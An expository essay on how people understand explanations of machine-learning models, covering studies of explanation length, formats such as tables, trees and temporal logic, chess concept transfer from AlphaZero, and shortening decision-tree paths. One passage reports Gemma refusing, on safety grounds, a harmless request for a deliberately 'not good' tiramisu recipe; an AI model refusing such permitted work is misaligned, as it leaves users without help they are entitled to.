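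The researchers suspected information overload. People faced with a screen full of numbers might not notice that an apartment had three bathrooms in only 726 square feet, an example from the 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Another possibility was anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. People who had just worked out the model's inflated price might have kept their own estimates close to it.

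The follow-up experiments help distinguish between overload and anchoring. The second experiment used lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, and got nearly the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw inside it were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. Either explanation could account for this. The fourth fits overload better than anchoring. People no longer had to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess of their own to anchor on, but those who saw inside the model still did worse. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

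Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then reanalyzed the first two experiments, comparing the four presentations. People who saw inside the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, and their own price estimates were the least accurate. They had the complete formula but predicted its results less well than people who had seen only examples of its output. This is a clear case of the explanation interface problem, with an explanation of just eight numbers. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

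### When people prefer the longer explanation

Other studies seem to show that people like long explanations. Kononenko (1993) reported that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because the rules were too short. They preferred the output of a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from every attribute. This output listed all the factors for and against a conclusion. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes this study and another in which Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of models. The students found the larger models more understandable on a data set about a subject they probably knew, but preferred the smaller ones on a data set about contact lenses, which they probably knew less about.

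Piltaver and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson for the opposite conclusion, that greater complexity goes with lower understandability. Later summaries disagree, perhaps because the two data sets differ.

Separating comprehensibility from plausibility resolves much of the conflict. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Kononenko's doctors could presumably apply a short rule easily, but they objected that it left out things that, in their experience, mattered. Allahyari and Lavesson likewise collected students' opinions about models and did not measure how well the students could use them.

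Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 1,000 judgments of which rule in a pair seemed more plausible. Each of the 158 pairs had a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. People tended to prefer the longer rule when the rules were about poisonous mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

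Part of this preference may come from misunderstanding. Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow a rule, but in ordinary speech "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, so some readers may have thought a longer rule covered more. When the researchers added test questions to screen out people who misread "and", the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. The extra questions also made far more people fail the entry quiz (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result for cities suggests that a rule can seem more convincing because the reader has misunderstood it.

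Showing people supporting statistics can also lead them to favour long rules. A rule with more conditions is often right for a larger share of the cases it covers, but it covers fewer cases. For example, a rule about English-language films was right for 52% of 995 films, and a longer rule that also required a release date of 2010 was right for 53% of 55. The difference means almost nothing because the second percentage is based on so few films. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people such figures, they found rules with higher percentages more plausible, but the number of films had no significant effect.

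A preference for detailed explanations can be harmful when the model is wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to accept the system's output when it was mistaken. With short explanations or none, people avoided this over-reliance but trusted the system less. A hospital that chose explanations only by asking users which they preferred could therefore choose the more dangerous kind.

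Some of the evidence for longer explanations is about understanding rather than plausibility. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, who varied how much of a recommendation system's reasoning they explained to users and found that more complete explanations helped users build accurate mental models of the system. The extra material in that study described how the system worked, whereas many of the extra rules in the alien experiments were irrelevant to the question. Ruth would lose time reading rules about other kinds of applicants, but the extra line showing that her new account will lower her average account age could save her from a failed application.

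## The same content as a tree, a table, a formula or a sentence

The length of an explanation depends partly on its form. A rule that needs thousands of branches as a tree may fit into one sentence, and both versions are equally true of the model. Readers may still find one much easier to use, and which one can depend on the question they want to answer.

### Equal information, unequal work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. Larkin and Simon admit that "quick" and "easy" are imprecise, since both depend on the reader's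 skills as well as the representation.

Larkin and Simon (1987) divide the reader's work into search (finding the relevant items), recognition (seeing that those items match something the reader knows how to use) and inference (drawing the conclusion). The form of a representation mostly affects the first two. In a list of sentences, the facts needed for one step may be far apart, and the reader may have to search the whole list for them. A diagram can put them next to each other. The form can affect recognition just as much, since a smooth curve or a peak is obvious on a graph but few people would spot it in a table of the same coordinates.

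Recognition also depends on training. A chess expert sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Larkin and Simon use the same idea to explain why physics students refuse to draw diagrams. They argue that a diagram is largely useless to students who haven't learned to reason from it.

Their evidence comes from models of problem solvers working on physics and geometry problems rather than from timing people. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2022) traces the idea to a 1970s debate about whether the mind contains image-like representations. The theory gives good reasons to expect that format matters, but a bank can't use it to work out which format its applicants will read best.

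### At least eight out of fifteen

Suppose the imaginary bank now uses a checklist of 15 yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least eight yeses. That sentence is an exact global explanation of the model. Ruth has six yeses, so any two more would get her approved.

The same model makes a very large decision tree because the tree has to repeat questions on different branches. For example, a smaller checklist with three questions and a pass mark of two makes a tree with six leaves. Questions 1 and 2 come first, and question 3 follows only if their answers differ. The tree therefore needs two identical copies of question 3, one after "yes, no" and one after "no, yes".

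With 15 questions, the tree can stop at the eighth yes, or at the eighth no, which leaves at most seven yeses. Every path to approval therefore ends with the eighth yes. Before it come seven other yeses and between zero and seven noes, in any order. If there are n noes, the number of possible orders is C(7+n, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding these up gives the number of leaves that approve:

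C(7,0) + C(8,1) + C(9,2) + … + C(14,7) = C(15,7) = 6,435

The leaves that refuse are a mirror image, so there are another 6,435 of them. The total is 12,870, which is also C(16,8).

Asking the questions in a different order cannot make the tree smaller. The path that approves an applicant with exactly eight yeses has to check all eight, because if it skipped one, it would also approve someone who answered no to that question and had only seven yeses. Each set of eight yeses therefore needs its own leaf, and there are 6,435 such sets. The same argument applies to sets of eight noes.

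A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that several branches can lead to the same node, so identical subtrees need to appear only once. If the checklist questions come in the same order on every branch, the subtree below a node depends only on how many yeses and noes led to it. The diagram therefore needs one test node for each pair of counts that leaves the result open. Both counts in such a pair lie between 0 and 7, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 test nodes. Most of the duplicates that the diagram removes are near the bottom of the tree. The tree contains 3,432 copies of question 15, one for each order of seven yeses and seven noes, and the diagram contains one.

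| Form | Size | A question it answers easily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table of every combination | 32,768 rows | What is the result for this exact set of answers? |
| List of rules for approval | 6,435 rules with eight conditions each | Are these eight yeses enough? |
| Decision tree | 12,870 leaves | Which question comes next, and when can I stop? |
| Decision diagram | 64 test nodes | How many more yeses or noes would settle the result from here? |
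| Sentence or formula | One line | Do some questions count more than others? |

A reader can still get Ruth's result from the tree by following a single path of 8 to 15 questions. But to find out from the tree whether question 3 counts for more than question 9, the reader would have to compare thousands of branches, while the sentence shows immediately that it doesn't.

The tree and the sentence are informationally equivalent, meaning that each can be derived from the other. A patient person could draw the tree from the sentence, but recovering the sentence from the tree requires noticing that a simple count explains all 12,870 leaves, which can't be seen from any single path.

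So the length of a model's explanation means little unless we know which language the explanation is in. Even "decision tree" is not specific enough. The trees converted from neural networks have tests that add up several inputs, and a tree with such tests could handle the whole checklist with one node that checks whether at least eight answers are yes. A designer who reports only the number of nodes leaves out how much work each node involves.

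But changing the language can't give every model a short description. Fifteen yes/no inputs have 32,768 combinations, and a model could give either answer to each, so there are 2^32,768 possible models, or about 10^9,864. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 10^1,477 texts of a thousand characters. Nearly all of the possible models therefore have no exact description that short in any one language. Useful models may well be more regular than one picked at random, but nobody can assume that a large tree has an equivalent short sentence.

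### Decision diagrams on credit data

The checklist is an ideal case for a decision diagram because the order of the answers never matters. A diagram saves less with real lending rules. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) extracted rules from neural networks trained on two sets of credit data, one from a large Benelux financial institution and one from Germany. They rewrote the rules first as decision tables and then as decision diagrams.

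In their tables, each input has its own row and each column is a rule, with the decision at the bottom. A dash means the input doesn't matter for that rule. The complete table for the Benelux data had 192 columns, and the German one had 6,600. The researchers merged columns that led to the same decision and looked for the best order of rows, which reduced the tables to 14 and 11 columns.

Decision diagrams gave little further benefit. For the Benelux data, the number of tests fell from 12 in the tree to 9 in the diagram, because the tree contained one group of tests twice. The German tree had 8 tests and no repeated parts, so the diagram also had 8. *Decision diagrams in machine learning*, a related study by some of the same researchers, reports earlier criticism that the theoretical savings did not always appear on real data.

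The tables may help more than the diagrams. Mues and colleagues describe a Benelux applicant whose case a reader can decide from four of the seven inputs by reading down the table. With the original list of five rules, the reader would have to find a failed condition in each rule before applying the default, which was to approve. The researchers expected people to work faster and make fewer mistakes with the table.

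### Which format people read best

The same four researchers, with Karel Dejaeger, later tested this expectation in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011). Inexperienced users answered questions about models presented as tables, trees or rules. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident.

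Tables did better than trees, which is surprising because tables of the kind Mues and colleagues describe contain a tree, and reading down a column means following one of its paths. The main difference is that every input has a fixed row in the table. A reader who wants to know about income knows where to look, whereas in a tree the income test may appear in several places or only on some branches. On Larkin and Simon's account, this would reduce searching. I think this is a likely explanation, but comparing finished formats cannot isolate the effect of fixed rows.

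Trees did better in a later experiment. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. Each person first watched short videos and made four predictions without any help. They then did the same kind of task with an explanation of the car's rules in one of four formats:

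- a decision tree
- a text description that a person had written for that tree
- a modified text with simpler language and indentation
- a program made of "if" and "else" statements.

People with the tree got an estimated 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the original text. When the researchers also accounted for confidence and each person's earlier predictions, people did better with either the tree or the program than with the modified text. But people rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program.

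The results differed greatly between readers. Participants with little computer science experience had better prediction scores with the modified text than with the tree or the program. Some people with little programming experience found the program confusing or discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners had no significant effect.

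### When no format is good enough

Robotics researchers sometimes describe a robot's behaviour in a formal specification, a set of conditions with exact meanings written in a logical language. One such language, signal temporal logic (STL), can express conditions such as "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491" or "y falls below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491". Many researchers have claimed that people can easily interpret specifications like these.

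Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers on temporal logic that made claims of this kind. None had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans would lose. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

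On average, people got 45% of the answers right. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have got about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications, but they also accepted specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the worse kind of mistake in a safety check.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the text. The text version replaced every symbol with English, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, but the longest had only 49 symbols, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

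A follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would improve people's performance. Some participants had active learning, some had it with feedback, and some had neither. Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The higher score is encouraging, but active learning probably didn't cause it, because participants without it did about as well.

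### Why the winner changes

| Study | Task | Most accurate format | What people preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Answer questions about a model | Table | More confident with tables |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | Predict a car's next actions | Tree | Rated modified text more useful than trees or programs |
| Siu and colleagues | Check whether every permitted plan wins | No significant difference | Text, by a small margin |

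One possible reason for these differences is the readers' training. The best evidence comes from Tambwekar and colleagues, because they compared people with different amounts of experience on the same task. They found, as Larkin and Simon would predict, that a tree or a program helps people who already know how to work through one.

Training explains less of the STL results. People more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores still varied widely among the 13 familiar participants. These participants were also very confident, about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that these experts had practised writing rules and reasoning with them, but not looking for ways a rule could fail. They also cite Vinter's research on another formal language, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation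 better than the type of training did. If that is also true of STL, a short lesson might not help much.

The question people had to answer seems to explain more. Predicting the car's next action requires following only one path through the tree, whereas Siu's participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. None of the three formats listed those plans, so participants had to work them out in their heads. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would explain why they accepted so many specifications that allowed a loss.

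Siu's team reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues and found some further support for this. In that study, people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic, and they were right more often than Siu's participants. But they were all students or researchers with some knowledge of the logic, and they chose between two answers instead of three, so the easier question may account for only part of the difference in accuracy.

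Neither explanation has had a proper test. To tell them apart, researchers would need to give the same model in several formats to trained and untrained readers, and ask each group both about single cases and about the model as a whole. They would also need more than one example of each format, because a result for one text is weak evidence about text in general. The original descriptions in Tambwekar's study came from crowdworkers, and a professional writer might have produced a text that worked better.

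If people struggle mainly with questions about all possible cases, another option is to stop asking them such questions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that shows a user sequences of events and asks whether each one is acceptable. After each answer, the program discards the candidate formulas that conflict with it. The user can also answer questions in plain language and never has to read a formula. In the worked example, the program settled on a formula after 16 labelled sequences, compared with 20 when the user gave no hint. The method assumes that the user labels each sequence correctly, and it can find the intended rule only if that rule is among the candidates.

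## When the explanation uses concepts the reader does not have

Suppose Ruth's bank replaces its loan table with one sentence: "We approve applicants in segment Q7." The sentence is easy to read and true of the model, but Ruth can't use it because she doesn't know what segment Q7 is. The bank could add a definition, but Ruth would need time to learn it, as the readers in the alien experiments did.

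A loan officer who reads fifty files a day would soon find "segment Q7" quicker than its definition. Ruth, who applies once, never would.

### What a label adds

In the bank's original table, test 3 is whether debt payments are above 40% of income. If someone renamed the four inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, test 3 would become "is x₂ above 40?" and the program would make the same decisions. As with Lipton's hidden units, a reader could get the right output but couldn't tell Ruth why the bank had refused her.

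A sceptic could conclude that decision trees and other logical models are no more interpretable than neural networks. One standard example of a readable model is a causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems clear because of its labels, but the calculations don't use them. With different labels, the same arrows could describe how exam season affects a student's sleep and diet, and through them her concentration and her marks. On this view, interpreting part of a model means finding out what it corresponds to in the world. Labelling a node "rain" doesn't make it respond to rain, and checking whether it does may be as hard in a logical model as in a neural network. The label can also hide the fact that nobody knows what the node responds to, which is obvious in an unlabelled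 network.

The sceptic is right that labels need checking, but the labels in small logical models usually describe values with a known source. The season can come from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. Labels can be wrong in ordinary software too. A field called "accounts in good standing" might include accounts that customers closed years ago, but a programmer can find that mistake by comparing the field's definition with the records. A deep network learns internal quantities that nobody defined, so there is no definition to compare their labels with.

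A model's structure can also be informative without labels. The renamed loan table still shows that no decision takes more than four tests and that x₄ matters only to applicants who reach test 5. If a model is simple enough, engineers can guarantee that its output will change smoothly in areas where they have no data. Guaranteeing this for a complex network takes much more work.

A model's size also affects whether people can understand it, as Lipton argued. A logical model that did the same task as a large network might need billions of nodes, and nobody would have time to write or read that many labels.

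Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. A program might recognise trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone who reads its code can predict that it will fail in autumn, so in one sense it is perfectly interpretable. Someone who sees only a node labelled "tree" will wrongly expect the program to work all year. The label makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful.

### Chess trees that experts could not follow

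Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learns decision trees from examples. At each node, it picks the test that best separates the classes, and it repeats this down each branch until the examples there belong to one class. Early researchers used it on chess endgames, where few pieces remain. A computer can find the correct result of such positions by searching all the possible continuations, so the researchers could check the trees.

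*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes decision trees that classified chess positions by how far away a forced win was. Chess experts found the trees hard to understand because they were so complex, even though researchers had carefully selected the board features the trees could use.

Although the experts knew chess well, they probably struggled partly because a single large tree doesn't contain the ideas that players reason with. In an ending with a king and pawn against a lone king, for example, a player asks whether the pawn can outrun the enemy king. A tree built from measurements of the board may spread that idea over many branches without it appearing explicitly in any of them.

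In the early 1980s, Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett developed a method called structured induction, which builds these ideas into the explanation:

1. A chess expert divides the problem into smaller questions and names each one.
2. The expert supplies example positions for each question, and ID3 learns a small tree that answers it.
3. A tree higher up uses that answer as a single test.

This can make an explanation much smaller. Suppose the overall answer is yes if any of eight named concepts applies, and each concept has its own tree with five leaves, two for yes and three for no. The eight small trees have 40 leaves between them, and the tree on top has nine. A single tree without named concepts would need a copy of the second concept's tree under each of the three "no" leaves of the first, then a copy of the third under each of the nine "no" leaves that result, and so on. If the concepts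 test different features, so that no branch is impossible, the number of leaves is

2 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁶) + 5 × 3⁷ = 13,121

A decision diagram would also remove the copies, but its shared parts wouldn't have names. With structured induction, the expert can check each small tree separately against a concept they already know.

The method needs an expert whose concepts divide the problem well, and that expert must do a lot of the work. It also makes the trees smaller and their tests familiar, so comparing a structured explanation with a single large tree can't show which change helped more.

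Ai and colleagues mention an early system that learned rules for chess endgames and limited each definition to seven clauses, give or take two, following Miller's estimate of short-term memory capacity.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term "human window" for the range of representations that people can both remember and carry out. Two ways of playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) fall outside it. A player could memorise the best move for each of the thousands of possible positions, which would take almost no calculation but far too much memory. Or the player could learn only the rules and search every continuation from an empty board, but the nine squares can fill up in up to 362,880 orders. A rule such as "make two threats at once" is within the window because it is easy to remember and quick to apply.

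Michie also proposed three standards for judging learning programs. The weakest requires only that a program make better predictions as it gets more data. The second also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. The highest, which he called ultra-strong machine learning, requires the program to teach its user to perform better than they would after studying the examples alone.

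Ai and colleagues turn this into a measurement. One group of people studies examples, and another studies the same examples with an explanation based on the program's rules. Both then work on new cases:

explanatory effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy from examples alone

The explanation is beneficial if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative. This test is harder to pass than simulation, where a reader can succeed by mechanically following rules while the rules are on the screen.

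According to Ai and colleagues, a 2018 study by Muggleton and others was the first to show that a program could meet Michie's highest standard. The explanations were short logic programs that a computer had learned from examples. They defined concepts through the relations between things. People who saw these definitions classified new examples better than people who had only the training examples. The study also found that comprehension depended on both a program's complexity and whether the concepts the computer had invented had meaningful names.

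### A game in which explanations helped and harmed

Ai and colleagues then looked for cases where a correct explanation makes people worse at a task. They began with noughts and crosses, testing undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Mechanical Turk. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers think the adults already knew the game too well to improve much, while the pupils had limited attention and got too much information.

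They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but people are unlikely to notice this.

The explanations came from a program that had learned winning strategies as logical rules. The rules used the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. All participants learned what a pair was. They answered 15 questions, practised on further positions and then answered 15 more questions. During practice, both groups saw the correct answers, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, including why the wrong moves were wrong.

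The main analysis covered 58 Mechanical Turk workers with middling scores on the first 15 questions, 29 in each group.

| Distance to a win | Strategy in the explanation | Effect on people's later choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One move | Make the move that wins | No clear effect |
| Two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
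| Three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can win in two | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

All three strategies were correct, and all the participants had learned the terms. Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window" that has one limit on learning a rule and another on using it.

The limit on learning concerns how many possible rules a person would have to consider. If the program has m templates for clauses, p basic concepts and at most j conditions in each clause, the number of possible programs with n clauses is about

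mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

The program in this study had four templates, two basic concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per clause. Each extra clause therefore multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32, so there are 1,024 with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. The researchers judged from written answers that the Mechanical Turk workers could manage about two clauses and a group of university students about four. The three-move strategy has seven clauses, and the researchers think people learned only part of it.

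A rule helps people only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols a program handles as it runs. The one-move rule doesn't reduce the work, because people would look for a winning move anyway. The two-move rule reduces it by letting them count pairs instead of thinking through the opponent's replies.

This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate of how many clauses people could manage comes from the same experiment the account is meant to explain, and each outcome comes from a single strategy. The three-move positions were also the hardest to play, so a different explanation of them might have done harm for reasons unrelated to the number of clauses. The student groups were too small to help, with seven people who had explanations and two who did not.

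Participants who wrote down their strategies seldom described them well. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 2 of 37 answers about two-move positions were high-quality in the group with explanations, and 1 of 33 in the group without. Since explanations clearly improved play in these positions, people may be able to use a concept before they can put it into words. A test that asks people to describe a model might therefore underestimate what they have learned.

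The study suggests that an explanation helps when readers can remember the whole rule, when using it saves them work and when they still have room to improve. Readers probably also need to know the terms, but the experiment didn't test this because both groups learned what a pair was. It didn't test the use of examples either. Ai and colleagues attached each explanation to a particular position because earlier studies had found that learners often get little from verbal advice without the problem in front of them. For harder strategies, they suggest teaching one short sub-goal at a time, much as structured induction divides a problem.

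### Teaching grandmasters without words

Structured induction and the pair rule rely on concepts that people already have or can learn from a sentence. But a program that plays a game better than any person may use concepts that no expert could name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself, and teach them to people.

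To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that it preferred with lines that it rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, on the activity of the units in one layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For a concept that the program is trying to promote, the score should be at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected one at every step:

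v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the rejected line. The inequality reverses for something the program avoids. The method favours solutions in which most of the weights are zero, so that each concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

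- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

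The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but the idea may not be wholly new to people. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activity, even though the network never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues accept that a discovered concept may be closely related to general ideas players already know, and note that any description in ordinary language will make it sound like an existing concept.

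The difference can be small. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still be better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players know about provoking weaknesses, but would not normally do it to prepare such a long-term sacrifice.

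Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

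| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the sample is small. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 extra correct answers, the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain may still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

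The design also leaves other explanations open. Everyone studied AlphaZero's moves before solving the final puzzles, so we can't tell how much they would have improved with practice alone. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players who routinely look for unusual ideas would be less susceptible to it. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with only four in each set, random allocation may not have balanced them. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the study can't show whether a second person would have learned the same one.

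If the improvement is real, people can learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone has a word for it. But the participants were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose them because the concepts might be just beyond what they already knew, but close enough to learn with help. A club player would probably learn little from the same positions.

### Coining words for a machine's concepts

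Examples can teach a concept, but they are an awkward way to refer to it afterwards. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for machine concepts people need to learn and human concepts machines need to learn. These words should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often.

Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long description in ordinary language might capture any concept, but they think it would be too cumbersome to use. Someone who had to describe a house instead of saying "house" would struggle to talk about houseboats or courthouses. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines learn to do things that people can't, and they reject the idea that larger models will come to share all our concepts.

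New words might also prevent the kind of mistake that the label "tree" caused. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine". The name would remind readers that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out. But a reader who doesn't know the new word learns less from it than from a familiar word that is roughly right.

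To show that the idea can work, they added new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the numbers for the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words carried human concepts to the machine:

- With a new word for "ensure" in a request for a long answer, Gemma met the required length much more often. With the ordinary word, it never did so on the requests they tested.
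- With a new word for variety, Gemma guessed a wider range of numbers between 1 and 9. Without it, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number.

Their third word was meant to convey Gemma's concept to people, rather than a human concept to Gemma. They had Gemma score its own answers, and trained a new version of "good" on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an answer that was extremely *not* good, it refused on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word did reveal something about its standards. But the difference in scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

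Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Someone new to the machine's "good" would find it as opaque as Ruth found "segment Q7". The experiments they describe measured how Gemma responded to the new words, but did not test what people learned from its answers. To apply Michie's criterion, researchers could show people some of those answers and ask them to predict which of two new answers Gemma would score higher.

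## Shortening an explanation and what that leaves out

Most designers who want a shorter explanation have to leave something out. Exact shortening removes material that isn't needed to answer the reader's question, and everything that remains is still true of the model. Approximate shortening replaces the real model with a simpler one that sometimes gives different answers.

### From a path to a sufficient reason

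The simplest way to shorten the explanation and keep it exact is to show one path instead of the whole tree. But even that path often includes tests that made no difference to the answer.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income (A) and no other loans (B), or who owns a home (C) and has a guarantor (D). The bank's decision tree checks A, B, C and D in that order, skipping any that can no longer affect the result. Omar has a high income, another loan, a home and a guarantor, so his path is A yes, B no, C yes, D yes. That path accurately records what the program did, but C and D alone were enough for approval. The bank would have approved Omar whatever his income, with or without the other loan.

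C and D together are a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are and contains no unnecessary values. A program can find one by starting with the whole path and trying to drop each value in turn. It can drop a value if the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with the opposite answer. Four of the seven leaves in Omar's tree are refusals, and an applicant can reach them only by answering no to C or D. The program can therefore drop A and B but must keep C and D.

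The gap between the full path and a sufficient explanation grows with the number of conditions in the rule. Suppose there are k pairs of conditions and meeting both conditions in any pair is enough. An applicant can meet the first condition in every pair but fail the second in all except the last. The path then has 2k tests, although the two in the last pair are sufficient. With ten pairs, the tree has 2,047 leaves and its longest paths have 20 tests. The gap can be even wider with a simpler rule. If a bank refuses anyone with at least one of m warning signs and checks them in order, an applicant with only the last sign gets a path of m tests, although that sign alone explains the refusal.

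Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured this redundancy in trees that two existing programs had learned from public datasets. They followed the path for each record and had a solver remove every condition it could. On many datasets, the share of unnecessary conditions in a path ranged from zero for some records to 80% or more for others. One program's trees were at most six or eight levels deep, and the average share over a dataset still reached about 60% in the worst cases. The other program's trees had even more redundancy. Each check took a small fraction of a second.

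They also looked at a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. They found by hand that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one of these paths were unnecessary. Making the whole tree small doesn't solve the problem either. Another of their examples, a tree for noughts and crosses, comes from research on optimal sparse trees, which are built to balance accuracy against the number of leaves. One path in it checks five of X's possible moves, but two of those checks are enough to determine the answer.

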